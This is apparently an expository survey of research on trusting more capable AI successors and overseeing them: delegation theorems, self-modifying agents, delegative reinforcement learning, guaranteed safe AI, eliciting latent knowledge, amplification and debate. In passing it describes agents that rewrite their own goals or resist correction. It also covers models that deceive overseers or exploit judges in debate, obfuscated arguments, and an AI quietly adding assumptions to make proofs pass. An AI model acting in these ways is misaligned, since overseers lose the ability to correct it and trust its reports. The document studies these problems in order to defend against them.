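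Dorst and colleagues prove that Total Trust holds exactly when, for every possible decision, you expect to do at least as well by letting the adviser choose as by picking any option yourself. This assumes the adviser chooses according to your goals. Total Trust also holds exactly when you expect the adviser's estimates to be at least as accurate as yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy.

The adviser whose recommendations are good 80 percent of the time shows why every threshold matters. Suppose it is 90 percent sure of each act it recommends, so it values each at +8, while we expect only +6. We still gain by following it. But if acting also carries a penalty of 7, the adviser expects to gain 1 and recommends the act, while we expect to lose 1. Someone willing to hand over every decision has to rule out such harmful overconfidence at every threshold.

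*Logical Induction* includes a companion theorem about quantities that yields roughly the Total Trust formula for a reasoner's own later estimates. This doesn't imply that a logical inductor should trust its later decisions too, because the equivalence between Total Trust and letting someone else choose assumes that each option has a fixed payoff in every state of the world. Counterfactual mugging violates this assumption, since the payoff after tails depends on what the agent would have done after heads.

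People usually defer to real experts only on particular subjects. The forum post *Local Trust* describes a forecaster, Alice, who always gives one of four probabilities of rain.

| Alice's forecast | How often she gives it | Your probability of rain on hearing it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 | 100% |
| 75% | 1/3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1/5 | 0% |

Before hearing her forecast, you think there is a 40 percent chance of rain. If you learn only that her forecast is at least 75 percent, your probability becomes exactly 75 percent, because her rare forecasts of 100 percent make up for her slight overconfidence at 75. You therefore satisfy Total Trust about rain, and you would rather let her decide any bet on it than decide using your own 40 percent. But it would be better still to hear her forecast and then decide for yourself, because when she says 75 percent, you should use 70. Total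 Trust compares an adviser's judgment with the one you held before hearing the advice, so it doesn't show that you should adopt the advice unchanged once you have heard it.

### Advisers with different goals

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, extend this work to an agent that may want something different from the principal, the person who delegates to it. They consider the agent's accuracy, its alignment with the principal's goals, and its reach, meaning the options and situations available to it. They assume that both parties maximise expected utility, which they acknowledge is rarely true of people or neural networks.

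The paper first considers when a principal should be willing to hand over every kind of decision to an agent. Its main theorem about misalignment requires that whenever she would prefer one act to another after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants, the agent prefers it too. The theorem assumes that the agent knows its own beliefs and goals and that the range of possible acts is wide enough. This requirement amounts to near-perfect alignment, so a principal who hands over every kind of decision needs far more assurance than one who hands over a single kind.

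For a single kind of decision, the answer depends on the probabilities and values involved. In one example, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. If she leaves it shut, she gets 0. Opening it is worth 2 on average, so she always opens it. Bob knows more because, before deciding, he learns one of the values that the box does not contain. But he values opening it at either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, with equal probability.

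If Bob wanted what Alice wants, his extra knowledge would raise her average to 14/6, or about 2.33. With his actual goals, her average across the twelve equally likely cases is 23/12, or about 1.92, so she should decide for herself even though Bob knows more. The paper reaches the same conclusion, but the score it prints for Bob omits two of the gains listed in its table.

Another example in the paper is less convincing. The box contains −400, 25, 100 or 225 dollars with equal probability. Alice would lose money on average by opening it, so she leaves it shut. Bob again rules out one value first. He values gains and losses by their square roots, and he charges $50. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that Alice should hire him. But Bob opens the box only after ruling out −400 or 25, which earns Alice an average of about $23 before the fee. After the fee, she is on average about $27 worse off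 than if she had done nothing. Their score counts avoided losses as gains, which can make an adviser look worth hiring when his fee exceeds what he earns for his client.

An agent with greater reach, meaning access to more options, can be worth delegating to even if it knows no more than the person delegating. Suppose Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and goals, but she can get three kinds of box and he can get those and two better ones. In the paper's example, choosing sensibly among the available boxes is worth 0.67 on average to her and 1.9 to him, so she could pay him any fee of less than 1.23 and still gain. Even an agent with opposed goals could be worth using if the worst of its options were better for her than the best of hers. But greater reach can also make delegation more dangerous, because the agent may have access to options worse than any of hers.

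A principal needs probabilities for the agent's goals, accuracy and reach to do any of these calculations. The paper suggests that she could delegate repeatedly and compare the results to learn which choice works better, but notes that this becomes less useful as the stakes rise. Like the tiling theorems, Total Trust concerns only what someone expects, so a principal who is wrong about an adviser can satisfy it and still lose by following the advice.

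### Two logical inductors

Demski's current project on trust between human and AI progress combines these ideas by modelling both kinds of progress as logical inductors. He says elsewhere that the case of an agent trusting itself is simpler but already difficult. The project studies agents that act on their current beliefs, which he considers closer to what happens at leading AI companies than his work on updateless agents.

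Demski describes the work in a 2026 LessWrong post, *What comes with cheap math?*. He and Anson Berns started by translating the results of *Deference Done Better* into the setting of logical induction. They also drew on *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, which makes those results relevant to AI safety, and on an unpublished sequel, *Margins of Misalignment*. The translation gave them an abstract criterion for when an AI is trustworthy, which they used to test particular proposals. Demski looked mainly for positive results and Berns for negative ones.

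The self-trust theorem does not settle the question, because a logical inductor trusts its later self only by virtue of both sets of prices belonging to one market, where traders can profit from a predictable gap between them. The human market and the AI's have no similar connection. Human traders who could see the AI's prices could bet on how often it is right, but they would learn only from questions that eventually get an answer. Another motive for the project is to work out how people should give an AI feedback on moral questions when they are unsure of the answers themselves, and such questions may never be settled.

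The results came from about two months of what Demski calls "vibe research". He and Berns talked weekly and exchanged transcripts of their conversations with AI systems. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did most of the work, and GPT 5.5 sometimes gave a second opinion. Demski had Claude check everything in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify each step of a proof. When he wrote the post, he had not read the Lean proofs or even the Lean theorem statements. He was studying the ordinary written proofs and questioning the AI about whether the Lean versions matched them. This had already exposed several large gaps between what the AI claimed and what Lean had verified, and he expected more.

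A successful Lean check shows that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that the formal statement means what its author intended or that the premises describe the world. An AI asked for a theorem can also make one easier to prove by adding assumptions. Demski thought there was a "somewhat good chance" that the results included something of real interest, but he wasn't sure that working this way had been faster than doing the mathematics himself. He released the transcripts and notes with a warning about their quality. He planned to write out the results in his own words and expected a rough draft to take at least a couple more weeks. No finished paper seems to have appeared by early October 2026.

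Demski lists several limits that would remain even if every proof were correct. The model leaves out updatelessness, and its agents "two-box". The term comes from Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a large sum in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a smaller sum in an open one. An agent that takes both boxes usually finds the closed one empty. The model could therefore go wrong when people and AI systems act on predictions of each other's choices.

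It also leaves out self-fulfilling prophecies. If an AI predicts that a bank will fail and depositors respond by withdrawing their money, the bank may fail because of the prediction. The human market would then have reason to trust the AI's next forecast because this one was accurate, even though it caused the failure.

Finally, Demski says the approach is only an outer-alignment scheme. It addresses what an AI system should be trained to do, but not whether training would produce a system that does it.

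## Do other theory programmes deal with trust in successors?

The four other theory programmes below deal with parts of the problem, but none shows how to trust a successor whose actions one cannot predict. Work on self-modification solves the case where an agent can foresee what every rewrite of itself would do. In Vanessa Kosoy's learning theory, a capable learner can avoid irreversible mistakes with help from a less capable adviser, and her wider agenda includes a plan for an AI that would pursue a person's goals better than the person can. Guaranteed safe AI mostly avoids the problem by checking a system's behaviour against a model of the world, whoever or whatever built the system. The Alignment Research Center looks for ways to learn what a system knows, and how often it will fail, without fully understanding it.

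### When an agent keeps its own goal

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, model an agent and its later selves directly. At every step the agent chooses both an action in the world and the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. It can make any modification at any time, which deliberately exaggerates what a real system could do. The agent's later selves are meant to keep performing well, as judged by its first utility function.

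Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each move. A bug in the interface lets the agent replace its utility function with one that gives every situation the maximum value of 1. Whether the agent uses the bug depends on how it calculates the value of its future.

Suppose the agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.99 per move, so that a steady reward of *r* per move is worth 100*r* in total. It now earns 0.6 per move on average. After the rewrite it would have no reason to prefer one move to another, and its average would fall to 0.1. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent, which would value the two options as follows.

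| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects future moves to come from | Value of no change | Value of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future utility function | Its current or future policy | 60 | 100 |
| Ignorant | Its current utility function | Its current policy | 60 | 60 |
| Realistic | Its current utility function | Its future policy | 60 | 10 |

The hedonistic agent changes its utility function because its later self will rate everything as perfect. The ignorant agent is indifferent because it does not realise that the change will affect its actions, so it may damage itself by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to keep its utility function unchanged.

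By the main theorem, if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal by the realistic calculation, every policy it later adopts will also choose actions that are optimal by its first utility function. The proof starts with the agent's choice of its next policy. A policy that would act worse after some possible observation has a lower expected value now, so an optimal agent does not select it. The policy it does select is therefore also optimal, and the same argument applies at each later step.

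Bill Hibbard had already proved a result of this kind in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). He showed that an agent that modifies itself only when it expects a strict gain will never modify itself. Everitt and colleagues point out that this holds even for ignorant agents, because an agent that is indifferent to a change will also reject it under Hibbard's rule. They drop the rule and prove that a realistic agent makes only harmless changes, however it breaks ties.

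The theorem has several other conditions:

- The agent knows which of its actions modify it and what those modifications do.
- Neither its utility function nor the observations it expects depend on the modifications themselves. This excludes worlds like counterfactual mugging, where a predictor responds to what kind of agent it faces.
- The guarantee covers only situations that the agent's own choices can lead to.
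- The theorem does not rule out wireheading, such as tampering with the chessboard program so that it reports wins.

Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well, since the realistic calculation is the expected value of the first utility function. The result is still useful to designers because it shows which errors in that calculation would give an agent a motive to change its goal. But to find an optimal policy, the agent must know how well every available successor would act in every situation it might reach. The proof-based agents lacked this knowledge, so the theorem solves only a restricted case of the successor problem, with no gap in ability between agent and successor.

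It also preserves mistakes. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic agent is not corrigible. If the agent is supposed to learn its values by updating its utility function, it will want to stop learning. It may also remove a rule that makes it explore, because exploring usually lowers its expected utility in the short run.

### A learner that asks before it acts

The realistic agent may start with a poor model of the world, and it may get no chance to learn from some mistakes. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, researchers often measure success by regret, which is how much less reward the agent gets than the best policy for its environment would have gotten. A trap is a state that makes large regret unavoidable once the agent enters it.

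*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example of a trap. Action *a* gives a reward of 1 each time, but using action *b* even once leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In a second environment, the actions are swapped. An agent that does not know which environment it is in cannot find out safely, and no algorithm does well in both. Most earlier guarantees assumed either that there were no traps or that the agent could start again after each episode. Neither assumption suits an algorithm that controls a spaceship or performs surgery.

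Kosoy's solution lets the agent hand single decisions to an adviser, such as a human operator. In each round the agent either acts itself or delegates. If it delegates, the adviser acts, and the agent sees both the adviser's action and what happens next. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes how the environment works and how the adviser behaves in it. The algorithm then works like this:

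1. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by how probable it currently is, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a fixed number of rounds.
2. Before each action, it checks all the hypotheses that remain. If any of them implies that the adviser would never take this action in the current state, it delegates.
3. It updates its probabilities on everything it sees, including the adviser's choices, and discards any hypothesis that has become too improbable.

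The second step keeps the agent out of traps because Kosoy assumes that the adviser never takes an action that enters a trap, and that in every state it has a probability greater than some small ε of taking an action that is optimal in the long run. If the true hypothesis is among those remaining, and all of them give the adviser some chance of taking an action, that action cannot lead into a trap.

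The adviser may otherwise be bad at the task. If no action is dangerous, an adviser who picks actions at random satisfies both conditions. An agent that always delegated to such an adviser would never do better than chance, whereas Kosoy's agent learns which actions yield reward and takes them itself.

The guarantee depends on the discount factor γ. The agent cares mainly about the next 1/(1 − γ) rounds, called its horizon. As the horizon grows, the bound on average regret per round shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)<sup>1/4</sup>, while the number of delegations grows roughly as (1 − γ)<sup>−1/4</sup>. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound falls to a tenth and the agent delegates about ten times as many decisions. The adviser therefore handles a smaller share of the decisions as the horizon grows. The guarantee is probabilistic because bad luck can make the agent discard the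 true hypothesis.

These bounds weaken quickly as the list of hypotheses grows. In the version that holds for every hypothesis, doubling its length requires a horizon more than 64 times as long to keep the same bound on regret. The analysis also covers only finite numbers of states and actions, and the designer must set the algorithm's parameters for a particular horizon in advance. Kosoy presents these as limits of the current analysis and expects that other bounds are possible.

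The assumption about the adviser is harder to relax. It has to hold in every state, including unfamiliar ones that a capable agent brings about. A surgeon knows which cuts are fatal in an ordinary operation but may not know which are fatal in a procedure the machine has just invented. The theorem therefore applies only if the weaker party reliably recognises irreversible harm, and it gives no way to tell whether a particular adviser does.

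Delegative reinforcement learning has no successor in the tiling sense. The agent's algorithm is fixed and sits outside the environment, so the agent cannot rewrite it. One could describe a harmful rewrite as a trap and have the agent consult its adviser before changing its own code. But the adviser would have to recognise dangerous rewrites, which is the judgement the tiling researchers wanted to explain.

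### Self-improvement in Kosoy's agenda

Self-improvement does appear in Kosoy's wider programme, which she surveyed in 2023 in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. She wants a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents that would let researchers prove that a given AI design is aligned. With such a proof, they would still need to become confident in the model's assumptions. She compares this to cryptography, where a secure protocol doesn't protect someone who uses a birthday as a password.

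Kosoy's closest counterpart to the self-modifying agent is the metacognitive agent, which can act in the world and also run programs of its choice and observe their output. It forms beliefs about computations this way, and could use those beliefs to plan better and perhaps to improve its own learning algorithm. Kosoy writes that the framework is closely related to MIRI's work on logical uncertainty, but she wants more than logical induction offers, including an agent that uses what it has already learned to improve how it learns.

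The metacognitive agent improves within a fixed framework instead of deciding whether to trust a separate, redesigned self. Researchers would prove a bound on how well the whole process performs, and that bound would replace the parent's approval of each successor. Kosoy warns that the bound could fail if the agent assumes that running a program never has side effects, because it might then simulate a hostile agent that escapes into the real world.

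Superimitation, another part of the agenda, is much closer to robust delegation. Kosoy defines it as a process in which an AI receives the policy of another agent, the "original", and pursues the same goals significantly better. To do this, the AI must infer the original's utility function from its policy. An exact inference is presumably possible only if the original is already almost ideal, which would leave little room for improvement. If the original is less capable, errors in the inferred goal might cancel out the benefit of pursuing it more skilfully.

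Kosoy proposes giving the AI an advantage that does not depend on a perfect inference. This could be more sensors or more available actions, but she finds that option disappointing because it doesn't make the AI a better thinker. She prefers to give it faster computing hardware, so that it can run calculations the original could not.

The full proposal must also specify whom the AI should imitate. Kosoy suggests that the AI could start in a room with its user, where each can closely observe and influence the other. The AI would then identify the user as the agent with which it has this close causal link. It would imitate the user only as they were before it began to influence them, so it would have no motive to change what the user wants.

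The standard that Kosoy hopes to prove resembles the shared starting point in the tiling theorems. She counts an AI as aligned if it approximately maximises the user's expected utility, calculated with the user's beliefs. A more capable AI can start from those beliefs and still reach better decisions than the user, because it will see more evidence and can calculate more. A user who has a utility function and a set of beliefs should, judging by these, choose to run an AI that meets this standard.

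This part of the agenda continues the problem of robust delegation, though with a person as the predecessor. In 2023, Kosoy called the alignment proposal informal and wrote that most of the work still lay ahead. She is relatively pessimistic about approaches that rely on corrigibility, so she places more weight on getting the user's goals right from the start. She thought many of the mathematical problems were ready for other people to work on, and a later review comment under *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* still named the number of competent researchers as the bottleneck.

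### Checking what the system does

A homeowner can trust a lock without trusting the locksmith, provided that someone else can test the lock well enough. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, apply this idea to AI systems. They describe a family of approaches with three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, along with how uncertain those effects are.
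- A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. This may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

One of their examples is an AI that translates software from C into Rust. The specification requires the new program to do the same thing as the old one and to be free of certain security flaws. The world model describes which inputs the program will receive and what an attacker can do. If the verifier proves that the translation meets the specification, it doesn't matter whether the AI that wrote it was honest, or whether anyone understands how it works.

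Dalrymple and colleagues say explicitly that their approach does not depend on how the core AI system was produced, and that the guarantee holds even if that system remains uninterpretable. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so a verifier can be far simpler than the system it checks, and a few hundred lines of human-written code can be enough.

The arrangement resembles Fallenstein and Soares's suggester, which had to supply a proof with each proposal. Guaranteed safe AI avoids the Löbian obstacle as long as an outside verifier checks each new system or output with a fixed method, because then no system has to prove that its own reasoning is sound.

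The obstacle could return if the output were another AI system that acted and built further systems without being checked again. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all the system's potential future effects that matter for safety, and these would include everything its successors did. The verifier would then need a general argument about successors whose actions nobody can predict, which is what the tiling researchers were looking for. Checking every generation would avoid this, but only if no generation could bypass the check.

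People also have to trust the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple calculation of how errors in the model weaken the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the system provably meets its specification within the model for *n* steps, it should do so in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>. For 1,000 steps, this is about 90 percent if ε is 1 in 10,000 but only about 37 percent if ε is 1 in 1,000. Attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs did not cover.

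They rank world models by how much safety each would provide. A learned simulator that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to be faithful simplifications of the laws of physics rank higher still. Engineers can build good models by hand for an aircraft controller, but they would probably need AI to write much of a model of the world economy or human behaviour.

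The difference in ability between the two sides matters again at that point, because the people who audit the model may not understand it well enough to notice what it leaves out. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and interpretable, and they note that such a model would amount to a general AI. They propose instead to specify a set of ways each person might behave and require safety under all of them. This makes the model easier to inspect, but if the set is large enough, the verifier may be able to approve very few plans.

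Some critics think the world is too complex for any such model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, stated or not. They also argue that if an AI can plan reliably enough to be a serious danger, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This last reply is weaker than the others because it shows at most that the AI could have such a model, whereas the guarantee requires one that people can check.

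The specification has a similar problem. A rule against collisions is fairly easy to write mathematically, but a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is not. A measurable proxy for harm may fail once a capable system optimises against it (Goodhart's law). Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could propose and criticise specifications, but people would then again depend on the judgement of a system they want to check.

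They were optimistic that AI could automate much of the work of producing proofs, since a system that only proves theorems needs to know very little about the outside world. Recent work on world models is less advanced. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a model of their environment while building a simpler symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. The complete agent is still only a proposal, but the paper cites earlier results as evidence that the combination is feasible, including some in which researchers could measure the error introduced by such simplification and others in which an agent improved its policy with a guarantee of safety.

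Yu (2026) reviews 163 works in the October survey *Towards Safe World Models* and concludes that a world model's safety cannot be inferred from how accurately it predicts. Errors can also enter through the system's observations, memory, planning or actions, and they can persist when the system updates itself on the results. Yu asks for measurements that would connect the model's behaviour to safety in operation. A guaranteed safe system needs that connection for a proof about its model to be a reason to trust the system itself.

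Guaranteed safe AI therefore avoids the problem of trusting a successor when people can state what they want and model the relevant part of the world. The code translator may be such a case. For a system that acts freely in society, people have to shift much of their trust from the AI to the world model and specification, which other AI systems may have helped to write.

### Finding out what the system knows

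Dalrymple and colleagues consider a weaker rule, that the chatbot must never give advice it "believes" is harmful. To check whether the chatbot follows this rule, people would need a reliable way to extract the beliefs of a system whose workings they do not understand. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, calls this problem eliciting latent knowledge.

Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem in 2021 with the example of an AI that guards a diamond. The AI predicts what a security camera will show. A thief might steal the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera, so the picture looks normal. The AI may represent the theft internally, because it needs that information to predict what happens next. Its owners want it to use that information to answer "Is the diamond still there?"

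They could train it on cases where they know the answer themselves, but two different methods would score equally well: reporting what the AI's own model implies about the diamond, and predicting what a person watching the camera would believe. The methods differ only when people are fooled, which is when they most need help, so training on more cases with known answers cannot separate them.

The overseer here would need only an honest answer about the results of the AI's actions, without having to predict those actions or understand the AI's plans. ARC therefore addresses the same need as Vingean reflection, with a human overseer and a trained network in place of a parent and its successor. The network has to keep reporting honestly as it learns things that its overseers don't know. The 2021 report presented this as an open problem and offered no method that works in every case.

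In its work on heuristic arguments, ARC looks for a kind of argument that is weaker than a proof but could still support conclusions about a network. A heuristic argument treats quantities as unrelated until somebody points out a relation, and it can always be revised. Suppose a system causes harm only if two internal safeguards fail on the same input, and each fails on 1 input in 10,000. If we know of no connection between them, a reasonable first estimate is that both fail on 1 input in 100 million. If someone then discovers that both depend on the same faulty component, the estimate could rise to nearly 1 in 10,000. Christiano, Eric Neyman and Xu studied this kind of reasoning in 2022 and called it the "presumption of independence".

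Such an argument could help with failures too rare for testing to find. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1 percent chance of revealing it. An estimate based on the network's structure might detect the risk without an example of the failure. The same approach could help with the diamond. If researchers had an explanation of why the camera normally shows a diamond, they could look for cases where the picture appears for a different reason, even if they could not say what that reason was.

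In late 2025, ARC narrowed its research to a more measurable goal, estimating a neural network's outputs from its internal structure more efficiently than by sampling many inputs and averaging the results. Success would be evidence that the method had captured something about how the network works. But each estimate would still be for a fixed network and a known distribution of inputs. A successor that rewrites itself, or changes the world in ways that expose it to new kinds of input, would need a new estimate each time.

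Heuristic arguments also give up the certainty that made proofs attractive to the tiling researchers. Someone who wants a network to look safe could mention only the relations that lower the estimated risk. If the person who found the shared component did not report it, the safeguards above would still appear to fail together on only 1 input in 100 million. An overseer who relies on a more capable system to find these relations therefore needs a reason to think that it has reported the ones that matter.

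## How can a weaker overseer judge a stronger system?

A weaker overseer can sometimes judge a stronger system with help from other AI systems. In iterated amplification, copies of the current model help a person train the next one. In debate, two models argue against each other, and a person or a weaker model decides which one won. Researchers have tested debate far more thoroughly than amplification. Debate tends to help when the model criticising an answer is better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. But judges still fall for misleading arguments, and models trained to win debates learn to exploit this.

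The term "scalable oversight" dates from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). Its six authors included Christiano, who had worked on the Löbian obstacle, and Steinhardt and Amodei, who had questioned MIRI's strategy in 2014. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes the term's original meaning as the problem of using limited human oversight effectively when training AI models. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires. The 2016 concern was lack of time, like that of a teacher with ten thousand essays to mark. The later definition also covers a teacher who cannot understand the essays, the kind of difficulty that MIRI's survey had included in robust delegation as informed oversight.

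Bowman and colleagues also found some encouraging evidence. They chose questions that specialists could answer but unaided people and the AI systems of the time could not. People who could chat with an unreliable model did substantially better than the model alone or people without help.

### A person and many copies of the model

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) considers tasks too large for one person to perform or judge, such as choosing between two designs for a public transit system. We could wait ten years to see which design works better, but a model would learn very slowly from such feedback. We could also reward the model for high user ratings, but it might learn to manipulate the users.

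In their method, a person, *H*, works with several copies of the current model, *X*. *H* breaks the question into smaller ones, such as what each design would cost and which passengers it would serve badly. Copies of *X* answer these, and *H* combines the answers into a verdict. *X* then learns to produce the team's verdict by itself, which makes it a better assistant for the next round. No outside measure defines a good answer, so *X* has to learn the goal from how *H* combines the copies' answers.

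A toy task from the paper shows how ability builds up. A permutation is a rule that moves each of 64 items to a new position, and the task is to find where an item ends up after *k* applications. *H* can always look up a single application. For 20 applications, *H* asks *X* where the item is after 10, then where an item in that position ends up after 10 more. At first *X* is useless, but *H* can work out two or three applications by looking them up. Once *X* has learned those, the team can handle four to seven, then eight to fifteen, and so on up to 63.

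*X* learned this task and four similar ones almost as quickly as a model trained directly on the correct answers. Direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers. Amplification consulted *H* only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task, because a second model learned to imitate *H*'s decisions and helped generate the rest of the training data. However, *H* was a program hand-written to split each task. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments do not show whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

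They expect that people often can, because organisations regularly outperform their individual members. The team doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies working together do only 10 percent better than one copy, *X* can still learn from them.

### An induction on alignment

The argument so far concerns only the quality of the training signal. The safety case for amplification is an induction that also requires each new model to be trustworthy. Let *X*ₙ be the model after *n* rounds of training.

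1. *X*₀ answers at random and contributes nothing, so the first team is in effect just *H*, who shares her own goals.
2. If *X*ₙ is trustworthy, then a team of *H* and several copies of *X*ₙ is trustworthy too, and more capable than *X*ₙ alone.
3. If a trustworthy team trains and oversees a model less capable than itself, the resulting model *X*ₙ₊₁ is trustworthy.

Every model in the series is therefore trustworthy. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the team both supplies the answers that the model imitates and oversees the model whenever the training target changes.

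A tiling argument likewise reasons that if an agent has a property and each step preserves it, every successor has it. But in tiling work, a weaker parent has to approve a stronger child whose actions it cannot predict. In amplification, the overseer is *H* with many copies of the old model, and the trainee is a single model that has yet to catch up with them. In the toy experiments, the trainee was always less accurate than the team it imitated. The overseer can therefore check particular answers instead of relying on a general argument about them, and should not need Vingean reflection.

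Tiling theorems also concern what an agent would prefer, which researchers can derive from a description of how it makes decisions. The third step of the induction, however, is a prediction about what training will produce, and it could fail even with a stronger overseer. The overseer mainly sees answers, and Christiano and colleagues point out that the trained model may solve a task completely differently from the team. A model could therefore give good answers throughout training for reasons that later lead it to give bad ones.

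The overseer also gets most of its strength from copies of *X*ₙ, which may all miss the same flaw in *X*ₙ₊₁. Christiano and colleagues argue that copies are easier to coordinate than employees because nobody has to manage their incentives or office politics. That is true only if *X*ₙ is already trustworthy, and the induction has to establish this at every step.

After many rounds, *H* on her own is far weaker than the current model and cannot check its answers without help from its predecessors. She has to trust the whole chain of overseers, a problem that *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) studies separately.

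### One short debate

Debate requires an opponent about as strong as the system, but not a stronger overseer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a basic zero-sum game in which two agents answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and that agent wins.

In their example, a judge is deciding where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The judge had not thought of this and now prefers Alaska. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, she resigns and Bob wins.

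The judge never has to compare every destination or weigh all the reasons for and against Bali. Those reasons form a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and the debate follows one path through it. The judge can learn something about the whole tree from that path only because either debater would have chosen a better path if there had been one. The judge therefore relies on a general belief that Alice will refute any false claim Bob makes, just as Deep Blue's programmers relied on a general belief about their machine.

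Irving and colleagues' central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They consider it an empirical question whether this holds in any particular setting.

### What the complexity analogy assumes

To see how far debate could in principle extend the range of problems a judge can decide, Irving and colleagues replace the human with a fast algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can solve the problems in the class P. If an agent supplies a solution to check, the judge can handle NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check once found. Each additional turn of debate takes it one level higher. If the number of turns can grow with the question, the judge reaches PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

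For example, suppose Alice claims that there are seven prime numbers from 0 to 15, when there are six. The judge asks her how many are in each half of the range. Her two counts have to add up to seven, so at least one is wrong, and Bob points to a wrong one. They repeat this on the half he picked until a single number is left.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 6 |
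| 8–15 | 3 | 2 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

The judge only has to add small numbers and notice that 15 is 3 × 5. For the first billion numbers, about 30 halvings would be enough.

The theorem shows that for any problem in PSPACE, there is some fast judge for which optimal play gives the right answer. It therefore assumes a judge who suits the problem and never makes a mistake about the last, simplest statement. Real judges may believe what they want to believe, or lose track of a long debate even if they can follow each step. Irving and colleagues hope there is a threshold of competence above which a judge is good enough, and they say only experiments can show whether people are above it.

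The other main assumption is that the debaters reach an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. The theorem assumes unlimited computing power and perfect play, and training produces neither. Training could also cycle, because two honest debaters may forget how to expose lies, which would let one of them start lying again. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results "analogies only" and say they don't know whether debaters close to optimal play would also be close to honest.

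"AI safety via debate" reports an experiment with images of handwritten digits that only the debaters could see. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, a weak image classifier. The classifier was right 59.4 percent of the time when it saw six random pixels, but the honest debater won 88.9 percent of debates that revealed six. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2 and 85.2 percent. When the liar did not have to name a digit in advance, the honest debater won only 74.4 percent of debates with six pixels and 59.7 percent with four. Neither debater could lie about a pixel, so the judge could rely on some facts with certainty, which is not possible in most arguments.

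### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob always knows which half contains the lie, but in other debates an opponent may know an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. This obfuscated arguments problem is the main objection to debate. Beth Barnes described it in 2020, after it came up in debate experiments.

The standard example is a large number *x* that is the product of two secret primes. Both debaters can quickly conclude from the Miller–Rabin test that *x* is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. Alice nevertheless claims that *x* is prime. She divides its possible factors into ranges and says of each range that it contains no factor of *x*. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but not which one. If he picks the wrong range, Alice defends a true statement and wins.

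This undermines the central claim, because the lie is easy to tell and almost impossible to refute. Unlimited computing power would solve the problem, but real debaters don't have it.

One reply, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), avoids splitting the argument up. It describes a game in which the debater with the correct answer has the advantage even with limited computing time, but the debaters have to write out a complete argument that a human could check. This is like requiring a programmer to document every part of a large program in advance, rather than defend only the line that a reviewer questions.

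### Giving odds instead of finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives Bob an easier job. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, only says how likely they are to be true. Alice must then choose a subclaim whose probability she thinks Bob got wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches a simple statement that a human can check. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she named its direction correctly, and loses if she did not.

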